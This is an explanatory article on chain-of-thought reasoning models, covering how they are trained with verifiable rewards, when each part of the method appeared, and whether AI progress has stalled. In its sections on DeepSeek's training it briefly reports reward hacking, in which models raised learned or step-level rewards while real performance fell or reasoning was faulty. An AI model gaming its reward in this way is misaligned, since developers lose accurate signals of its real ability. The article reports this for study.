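# Chain-of-thought reasoning models: how new they are, how fast they have improved, and whether AI progress has stalled

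## What reasoning models are, and what a stall would be

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. The training is mostly reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI released the first such model to the public in September 2024, and the rest of the industry soon prioritized the same kind of training, as Lambert recounts in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

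People have repeatedly said that AI progress has stalled. Others have replied that reasoning training, the main current method, is too new to support that conclusion.

### Language models and how developers train them

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of a word. To write, the program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs again, so everything it has already written becomes part of its input. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts.

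The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. Researchers track progress with pretraining loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. The result is called a base model.

Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes pretraining as imitation of human authors, and illustrates the weakness of imitation with a driving game. Around 2009 Stephane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network to copy how he played. He drove well, so his recordings contained few examples of a car near the edge of the track. When the network's car drifted a little, it reached situations it had little data for,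 made a worse mistake, and left the road. Long answers from a language model can go wrong in a similar way, because an early mistake changes the text that every later token depends on.

Developers call all training after pretraining post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the developer lets the model attempt a task, gives the attempt a score called a reward, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For chatbots, the score originally came from a second model trained to predict which of two responses a human rater would prefer. For mathematics, a short program is enough. Lambert gives the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20, where the program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's solution against a set of tests. These automatic scores are called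 verifiable rewards, and reasoning training relies mainly on them.

### The chain of thought

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. The standard illustration comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 of them for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? In substance, the two outputs were these:

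| Way of answering | Output |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 27 |
| Chain of thought first | The cafeteria began with 23 and used 20, which leaves 23 − 20 = 3. It bought 6 more, and 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

The written steps help because the model can use them. Once it has written "3", the next step is an easy sum, whereas an immediate answer requires both operations at once. Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations. To check whether the extra tokens merely gave the model more computation, they had it write a row of dots in place of reasoning. To check whether the exercise only called up relevant knowledge, they had it write the chain after the answer. Neither variant did noticeably better than answering directly. Models far below about 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical chains and gained nothing, and on single-step problems even the large models gained little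 or did worse.

People often call this text the model's "thinking". IBM's *What is a reasoning model?* warns that such terms are more convenient than literal. The model produces a chain of thought token by token, like any other output.

### Prompting, training and sampling

Three different practices produce better answers through written reasoning, and discussions of AI progress often run them together.

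Prompting changes only a model's input, not its parameters. Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples before each arithmetic question, and the models continued in the same style. For the largest models, this more than doubled the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. When a user left the examples out, the models behaved as they had before.

Reasoning training changes the parameters, so that the model reasons at length without any examples. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company began with a base model and gave it no human-written solutions to copy. For each question the model produced 16 answers, a program assigned each answer a reward *r*, and the training algorithm converted the rewards into relative scores:

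*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. (This example leaves out the real run's additional reward for putting the reasoning between the proper tags.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely, then moves on to new attempts. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and there is nothing to reinforce. The method therefore needs a base model that succeeds at least some of the time.

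DeepSeek's reward depended only on the final answer and the format, not on how the model reasoned. The answers still grew longer as training went on, and the model increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches.

Sampling runs the model many times without changing the prompt or the parameters. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, drew 40 chains of thought for each question and took the most common final answer. With Google's PaLM model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. They attributed the gain to correct chains of thought agreeing on an answer more often than mistaken ones do. Voting requires answers that can be counted as the same or different, so it suits arithmetic problems better than essays.

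Results on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, show the effects of training and sampling separately. The appendix to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives the figures for o1 and for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without reasoning training.

| Model | One answer per problem | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% (64 answers) |
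| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% (64 answers) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, before reinforcement learning | 15.6% | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, after reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 86.7% (16 answers) |

Voting added 4 to 9 points, while the gap between the trained and untrained models is more than 60 points in both pairs. DeepSeek's pair is the cleaner comparison because it follows a single model through its training. OpenAI did not identify the base model behind o1 in its post, and o1 may differ from GPT-4o in other ways.

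Even DeepSeek's 62-point gain does not measure the effect of training alone, because the trained model also wrote much more per question. The computation used to answer a question is called test-time compute (or inference-time compute), and OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. So training and test-time compute are separate quantities, though they tend to grow together. A developer pays for training once but pays for test-time compute with every question.

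Test-time compute can take several forms. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes lengthening a single chain, producing many finished answers and choosing among them, and searching over unfinished answers by extending the promising ones and dropping the rest. These methods fail in different ways. If a single chain starts from a misconception, the model has to correct it along the way. A large pool of answers is more likely to contain a right one, but if an imperfect scoring model chooses the answer, a bigger pool also contains more wrong answers that happen to score well.

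A benchmark score depends on how a model's answers are sampled and selected, as well as on the model itself. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the AIME with one answer per problem, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 answers per problem. A chart of progress over time that plotted the first score and then the second would show a 19-point improvement, even though the model had not changed. Hariri and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat the model, the sampling procedure and the compute budget as one system, and to report all three.

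### Level, rate and four ways a trend can change

Progress can mean how capable the best available models are on a given date (the level) or how much that capability rises per year (the rate). If a new model is only slightly better than the last one, the difference in level is small, but the rate also depends on how many months separate the two models.

A stall is a fall in the rate of improvement to near zero. In a slowdown, capability keeps rising, but more slowly than before. A one-off jump raises capability once, after which the old rate resumes. A lasting change in the rate makes each later year's gain larger than before, or smaller in the case of a slowdown. The scores below are invented. In every row, capability rises by 10 points a year until year 3, after which the rows differ.

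| Case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Stall | 100 | 110 | 120 | 121 | 121 | 122 |
| Slowdown | 100 | 110 | 120 | 125 | 130 | 135 |
| One-off jump | 100 | 110 | 120 | 145 | 155 | 165 |
| Lasting rise in rate | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 |

In year 4 the jump and the lasting rise look much alike, with the jump slightly ahead. They separate only from year 5. In the jump scenario, the gain drops from 25 points in year 4 to 10 in year 5. Someone comparing only those two years could easily take this for a slowdown, though 10 points a year was the normal rate before the jump.

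Statisticians have a standard way to pull these cases apart. Epidemiologists use it to judge, for instance, whether a new health law changed the course of a disease, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give a tutorial. In the form that their 2020 corrigendum sets out, the model is

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*X* + β₃(*T* − *T*₀)*X*

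*Y* is the outcome, *T* is time, *T*₀ is the moment of the intervention, and *X* is 0 before that moment and 1 after it. β₁ is the old rate, β₂ is the level change, and β₃ is the change in slope. With *T*₀ at year 3, the one-off jump in the table has β₂ = 15 and β₃ = 0, while the lasting rise has β₂ = 0 and β₃ = 10. The slowdown has β₃ = −5. In a stall, β₃ nearly cancels β₁. Real data can contain both a jump and a new slope. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, allows for both when it compares reasoning models with their predecessors.

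Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating, steady or slowing can depend on the scale used to measure it. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Suppose it doubles each year, from 10 minutes to 20, then 40, then 80. The yearly gains are 10, 20 and 40 minutes, so progress is accelerating when measured in minutes but constant when measured in doublings. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the time horizon, which amounts to counting doublings, so a straight line on its charts already means exponential growth in minutes.

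Scores also stop rising when models get nearly everything right on a test, even if the models keep improving, so a flat score on such a test isn't evidence of a stall. GSM8K had reached that point by 2024, when OpenAI wrote that it no longer distinguished the leading models.

Trouble with one ingredient of progress does not amount to a stall in capability. In November 2026 the expert panel behind Stanford's AI100 study concluded that building AI with ever more computing power and data was running into limits of cost and supply. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel also found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes rapid improvement during 2025 in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics. The two reports are compatible because inputs, economic returns and capability can change at different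 speeds. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites OpenAI measurements showing that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

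## When each part of the method appeared

Researchers had published most parts of the method by the end of 2022, almost two years before the public could use a reasoning model. OpenAI then combined them in a leading model, o1-preview, and most of its competitors followed within months. The method is nearly five years old if counted from the earliest papers, or barely two if counted from o1-preview.

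### Research before o1

Training a model to write out its solutions is older than the phrase "chain of thought". Wei and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Ling and colleagues with training a model from scratch to produce steps in ordinary language. The training data was the difficulty, because people had to write the solutions, which cost far more than collecting pairs of questions and answers.

In October 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI), which introduced GSM8K, addressed a different weakness of language models, their inability to correct their own mistakes partway through a solution. The researchers let the model try many times instead. They trained a GPT-3 model on worked solutions, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model,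 the verifier, to predict those marks. On a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

This work already had two parts of the later method: a program marked the answers, and the system spent extra computation on each question. But the model that wrote the solutions was not trained using the verifier. Cobbe and colleagues also found that, with a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose until there were about 400 solutions to choose from and then fell. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

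A few weeks later, in *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model wrote that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer. The models trained on numbers of up to eight digits and were tested on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer numbers, while models with one improved steadily with size. The new part was working through a long calculation in text. However, the researchers had to design the steps by hand for each kind of task, and the model only learned to copy them.

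Chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues published in January 2022, replaced the special training with a handful of worked examples in the prompt. In May, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step", added before the model's answer. With a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight worked examples raised it to 48.7%, so one generic sentence gave most of the benefit. The sentence did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions. Like any prompt, it could only draw on what the model had already learned in training.

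### The first models trained on their own reasoning

Between those two prompting papers, in March 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, took the step that most resembles modern reasoning training. They had a model learn from reasoning it had written itself. Their procedure was a loop:

1. Prompt the model with a few worked examples and have it write reasoning and an answer for every training question.
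2. Keep the reasoning that ended in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, show it the right answer and have it write reasoning that leads there.
4. Train the original model on everything collected, without the hints, and start again with the improved version.

Without the third step, the model would eventually have stopped improving, because it could not learn from questions it could not yet solve. The hints helped greatly with arithmetic, where a single round raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%, but they made little difference on school word problems.

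Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that the loop approximates reinforcement learning. Let *x* be a question, *r* the model's reasoning, *ŷ* its answer and *y* the correct answer. If *J* is the expected number of correct answers, the direction in which to adjust the parameters is

∇*J* = Σᵢ E[ 1(*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ) · ∇ log *p*(*ŷ*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) ]

The term 1(*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ) equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Training therefore makes the reasoning that led to right answers more likely. Wrong answers add nothing to the sum, which corresponds to the loop discarding them. DeepSeek's later formula also makes wrong answers less likely.

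The 6-billion-parameter model reached 72.5% on a commonsense test, close to the 73.0% scored by a GPT-3 model 30 times larger that was trained to answer directly. On GSM8K it reached only 10.7%, up from 3.1% with prompting alone. The method did not work on the even smaller GPT-2, which almost never produced correct reasoning to learn from.

The reasoning also stayed short. On the GSM8K training problems, the model used as many calculation steps as the human solution a little over half the time, and when the numbers differed, it usually used fewer. In DeepSeek's training run, by contrast, answers grew much longer.

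In November 2022, a DeepMind team tried a similar loop on a model with 70 billion parameters. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared judging a solution by its final answer with judging it by every step. In each case below, the model wrote 96 solutions per GSM8K problem, and the team used the most common final answer as the model's answer.

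| Version of the model | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 41.5% | not measured |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Training on human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

A model rewarded only for its final answers did almost as well as one trained on thousands of human solutions. This is early evidence that verifiable rewards can train a model to reason, and it came 22 months before o1-preview. The last column shows that a model trained this way can earn its reward with bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues got their lowest error rate, 12.7%, by starting from the human solutions and adding a learned scoring model. They used only one set of grade-school problems, so the experiment didn't show whether the approach would work on harder ones.

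OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, May 2023) used a base version of GPT-4 and MATH, a benchmark of much harder questions. People labeled 800,000 individual solution steps as good, bad or neutral, and the researchers trained a verifier on these labels. Choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, the verifier picked a correct one for 78.2% of a 500-problem test set. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the researchers were confident GPT-4 had not seen in training, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

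Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out training the solver itself with reinforcement learning, which they called "a natural next step". By the middle of 2023, none of these papers had trained a strong model on its own reasoning about hard problems. Two groups had trained solvers on their own reasoning, but with weaker models and mostly easy problems. OpenAI had published work with a strong model and hard problems, but had trained only the verifier.

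### o1-preview and its launch results

OpenAI released o1-preview, known internally as "Strawberry" (Metz, 2024), to ChatGPT users and some outside developers on 12 September 2024. At launch, it could not browse the web or accept files. OpenAI wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to notice and correct its mistakes. Three years earlier, Cobbe and colleagues had found that language models could not do this. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the training data.

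The 74% score on the 2024 AIME came from the full o1 model, which OpenAI did not release until that December. The model that people could use in September scored 44.6%.

| Benchmark (one answer per problem, except Codeforces) | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics contest | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH, competition problems | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, expert science questions | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
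| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

OpenAI reported GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% in the text of its post and 9.3% in the appendix, without explaining the difference. In simulated Codeforces contests that allowed ten submissions per problem, GPT-4o's rating was higher than those of 11% of human competitors, o1-preview's was higher than 62% and o1's was higher than 89%. On GPQA Diamond, o1 outscored experts with doctorates whom OpenAI had recruited to answer the questions. OpenAI added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in every respect.

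In 2023, Lightman and colleagues needed a separate verifier and a very large pool of solutions to reach 78.2% on MATH. The MATH row shows that o1-preview scored higher with one answer per problem. Part of the difference may come from a better base model. OpenAI also ran o1 at its highest test-time compute setting unless it stated otherwise, so the scores in the o1 column reflect heavy use of compute as well as a new kind of training.

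The improvement was uneven from the start. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy in physics rose from 59.5% with GPT-4o to 92.8% with o1, but accuracy in biology rose only from 61.6% to 69.2%. In OpenAI's blind comparisons, people strongly preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing and language tasks.

### How the method spread

OpenAI announced a successor, o3, on 20 December 2024, just over three months after o1-preview, and released it in April 2025. Within six months of o1-preview, six other companies had also put out reasoning models. The blog post *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* traces the sequence. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 on 20 November 2024, and Alibaba released QwQ the same month. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December. DeepSeek released the full R1 on 20 January 2025, the same day that Moonshot,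 another Chinese company, released Kimi k1.5. In February, xAI released Grok 3 and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

DeepSeek-R1 was important for more than its scores because DeepSeek published the model's parameters and described how it had trained them, whereas OpenAI had kept its training method secret. Other developers now had a method to follow, and academic researchers had something to test.

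During 2025, AI companies also began to drop the distinction between reasoning models and other models. Anthropic made long reasoning a setting that users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet could turn on or off. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March with reasoning always on. OpenAI described GPT-4.5, released in February, as its last model without a chain of thought. In August it launched GPT-5 with a router that sent each question to a faster model or to one that reasoned longer.

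When Epoch AI updated its capability index in September 2026, it classified every model released after GPT-4.5, which came out on 27 February 2025, as a reasoning model. It classified only seven earlier models that way: o1-preview, o1-mini, o1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch's data contain 32 models released from the day of o1-preview to the day of GPT-4.5, so reasoning models made up about a fifth of releases in that period.

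That jump is partly due to the rule, which Epoch says it adopted for simplicity. In July 2025, for instance, Alibaba released two versions of the same Qwen3 model, one called "Thinking" and one called "Instruct", and the rule counts both as reasoning models. The rule therefore exaggerates how completely ordinary models disappeared, but it is a fair description of the top of the field. Every model that set a new record on Epoch's index after GPT-4.5, from Gemini 2.5 Pro through o3 and GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, reasons at length.

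Usage shifted toward reasoning models more slowly than the frontier did. According to *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, by the end of 2025 they accounted for about half of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Reasoning models' share of questions was probably smaller, since they write more tokens for each one.

### When OpenAI started

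Press reports give some idea of when the project behind o1-preview began. Citing two unnamed sources, Reuters reported in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (November 2023) that several researchers had written to OpenAI's board about a powerful discovery. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI acknowledged a project called Q* in an email to staff after Reuters contacted the company, and the system could reportedly pass basic mathematics tests. These stories appeared ten months before o1-preview was released, so they cannot show by themselves that Q* developed into it.

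Later accounts of the people involved make the connection to 2023 more plausible. Hunter Lightman, the lead author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on a team called MathGen, which was teaching models to solve high-school competition problems. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* describes that team as instrumental to the company's reasoning models. A rewritten version of the article, published by All Global News under the same title, adds that OpenAI set up another team after advances in 2023 and that its work contributed to o1. The evidence therefore suggests that the effort that led to o1 began in 2023, with groundwork on mathematics from 2022. It does not show in which month OpenAI first trained a model this way.

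### How old the method is

Here are the ages of the main parts in early December 2026.

| Date | What appeared | Age in years |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Verifier that chooses among many solutions | 5.1 |
| Late 2021 | Scratchpads | 5.0 |
| January 2022 | Chain-of-thought prompting | 4.9 |
| March 2022 | Training on a model's own correct reasoning (STaR) | 4.7 |
| May 2022 | "Let's think step by step" | 4.5 |
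| November 2022 | Reinforcement learning on final answers at 70 billion parameters | 4.0 |
| May 2023 | Verifier trained on 800,000 labeled steps | 3.5 |
| November 2023 | First press reports of Q* | 3.0 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview, the first public release | 2.2 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, with a published training method | 1.9 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 |
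| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.3 |

The finding that language models answer better when they write out their steps dates from January 2022 at the latest, so researchers have had nearly five years to test it. The idea of training a model on reasoning that led to correct answers is almost as old. Zelikman and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues wrote about it before 2024.

Claims about how fast the leading models have improved under the new method need a later starting date. No one outside the companies could measure a reasoning model before 12 September 2024, so the public record is just under 27 months long. The record for comparisons across the whole industry is shorter, because most developers had no comparable model until early 2025. Independent research into how the training works dates mainly from the release of DeepSeek-R1, less than two years ago.

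Judging by the 2023 date, OpenAI, the best-informed developer, has probably been looking for improvements for at least three years. If the easiest gains come first, it may have made some of them before the public saw any results.

*Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* argues that the real break in 2024 was commercial, because OpenAI turned reasoning into something customers could buy and adjust. The paper is right that the ideas were older, but it understates how much the results improved. The earlier papers that trained models on their own reasoning mainly used arithmetic, commonsense questions and school word problems. o1-preview solved more than four times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o.

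Counting from 2022 to argue that the method has had time to run its course includes more than two years before any developer had released a reasoning model. But if people count from September 2024 to argue that the work has only just begun, they leave out OpenAI's private work and the published research it could build on.

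## Training experiments: how long reasoning is learned, and whether it adds ability

Most of what outsiders know about reasoning training comes from DeepSeek's account of R1. In September 2025, Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), with a long supplement on the data, costs and failed attempts. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), one researcher says R1 may have inspired almost all of that year's reinforcement learning work on language models.

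Researchers disagree about whether this training can add new abilities or only makes a model reliable at things its base model could already do occasionally. If it only improves reliability, the gains should run out once the model is reliable, unless developers also improve the base model. That limit does not apply if training can add new abilities.

### One step of training

DeepSeek introduced its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in an earlier paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training. GRPO computes the relative scores described above, which researchers call advantages, by comparing each answer's reward with those of the rest of its group.

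Suppose the question is the sum of all primes below 20, and the model writes these eight answers (an invented example):

| Final answer | Mistake | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | none | 1 | +1.29 |
| 78 | counts 1 as a prime | 0 | −0.77 |
| 77 | none | 1 | +1.29 |
| 58 | leaves out 19 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 75 | leaves out 2 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 77 | none | 1 | +1.29 |
| 60 | leaves out 17 | 0 | −0.77 |
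| 86 | counts 9 as a prime | 0 | −0.77 |

The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. A right answer therefore gets (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 = +1.29, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 = −0.77. The numbers change with the difficulty of the question:

| Right answers in a group of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in group | 0 |
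| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in group |

If the model gets a hard question right only once, that answer gets the strongest reinforcement. Questions that the model always or never gets right contribute nothing to training. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

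The full objective, which the algorithm tries to make as large as possible, also limits how far the model can move:

*J* = E[ (1/*G*) Σᵢ ( min( *ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) · *A*ᵢ ) − *βD* ) ]

- E is the average over questions, *G* is the number of answers in the group, and *A*ᵢ is the advantage of answer *i*.
- *ρ*ᵢ is the probability of answer *i* under the new parameters, divided by its probability under the parameters that produced it. It starts at 1, and a value of 1.1 means the answer has become 10% more likely.
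- The clip function holds *ρ*ᵢ between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. If *ε* is 0.2, a right answer stops adding to the objective once it is 20% more likely than before, and a wrong one stops once it is 20% less likely.
- The min makes the limit one-sided. If an update makes a wrong answer more likely, the full penalty applies however large the change.
- *D* measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy, and *β* sets the price of drifting.

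The limits exist because a handful of answers is a noisy sample. DeepSeek kept them loose for R1-Zero, setting *β* to only 0.001 and replacing the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could change a lot over the whole run.

In GRPO's basic form, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a chain of thought contains a mistake, then a correction and the right answer, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction. Averaging out this effect takes many examples.

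The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. According to the supplement, this is hard for long reasoning because later text may revise or contradict what came before. GRPO saves memory by dropping the second model, but Lambert notes that it usually needs far more answers per question, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. DeepSeek found that PPO came close to GRPO on MATH problems after careful tuning, so GRPO's main attraction was that it needed fewer computing resources.

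### What a program can mark

For reasoning, DeepSeek collected four kinds of questions:

| Type | Number of questions | How the program marked an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Compared the final answer with the known one |
| Code | 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug fixes | Ran tests on the code |
| Science | 22,000 | Checked which option the model had chosen |
| Logic | 15,000 | Compared the option or number with the known one |

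DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. Other developers need not do the same. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists valid proofs, satisfied constraints and simulator scores as possible rewards, along with correct answers and passed tests. R1 used only a few kinds of automatic check, and each new kind allows this training to cover more tasks.

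Even automatic grading can reward bad reasoning when the model guesses correctly. The science questions had four to eight options, so a random guess would earn the reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. Scores from a learned model are easier to exploit. When DeepSeek trained with a model that scored helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell, a problem researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks. It describes training at scale on tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, as an open problem.

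DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps, which had helped Lightman and colleagues choose among finished solutions. The step scores were useful for ranking answers, but in large-scale training they led to reward hacking and did not help enough to justify the extra computation. A tree search modeled on the Go program AlphaGo did not scale well either, partly because text has far more possible continuations than a board game. DeepSeek wrote that these failures don't mean the approaches can't work.

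### The R1-Zero experiment

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, in separate tags, but gave no advice on how to reason. In each training step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

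This run raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem. The supplement shows that most of the later improvement was on hard problems. On the easiest three of MATH's five difficulty levels, accuracy soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, it climbed from about 55% to about 90%.

As the answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The simplest explanation is that answers with more checking were right more often, so training reinforced checking.

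At training step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Guo and colleagues report that accuracy and answer length then jumped. Anyone who had judged the method by its results just before that step would have underestimated it, because the old length limit was holding the model back.

R1-Zero may not have developed this behavior by itself, because its base model had read web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI models and may have picked up the style there. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include such text, and Scientific American reports that the company told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

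A second experiment is better evidence because the starting model's training data could not have included text from OpenAI's reasoning models. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 contest, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary chat version of the same model. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce large gains without examples from OpenAI's reasoning models, though the 7-billion-parameter model still scored far below R1-Zero.

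How much reinforcement learning improves reasoning depends heavily on the base model. In DeepSeek's early experiments with smaller models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, answers grew longer but also repetitive, and AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. Reinforcement learning alone produced substantial gains when the company moved to models of 32 billion parameters and more. Better pretraining may therefore improve reasoning in two ways, by giving reinforcement learning a better starting point and by making it more effective.

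### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages:

1. It collected several thousand correct solutions by R1-Zero, rewrote them in a readable, conversational style with the help of people and another model, and trained the base model to imitate them.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning questions, with an additional reward for keeping to one language.
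3. It had the resulting model write many solutions and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, then trained the base model on the whole set.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again for 1,700 steps. Only the last 400 included rewards from models of human preference, because longer use can lead to reward hacking.

The table shows the model's results at these stages. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and AlpacaEval compares its answers to general requests with another model's.

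| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1,444 | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 66.1% | 1,534 | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 70.7% | 1,687 | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 71.2% | 1,746 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The four stages made R1 much more useful and better at programming contests, but they raised its AIME score by only 2 points and lowered its GPQA Diamond score by 4. The first stage lowered the AIME score by 19 points, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of rewritten examples. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss.

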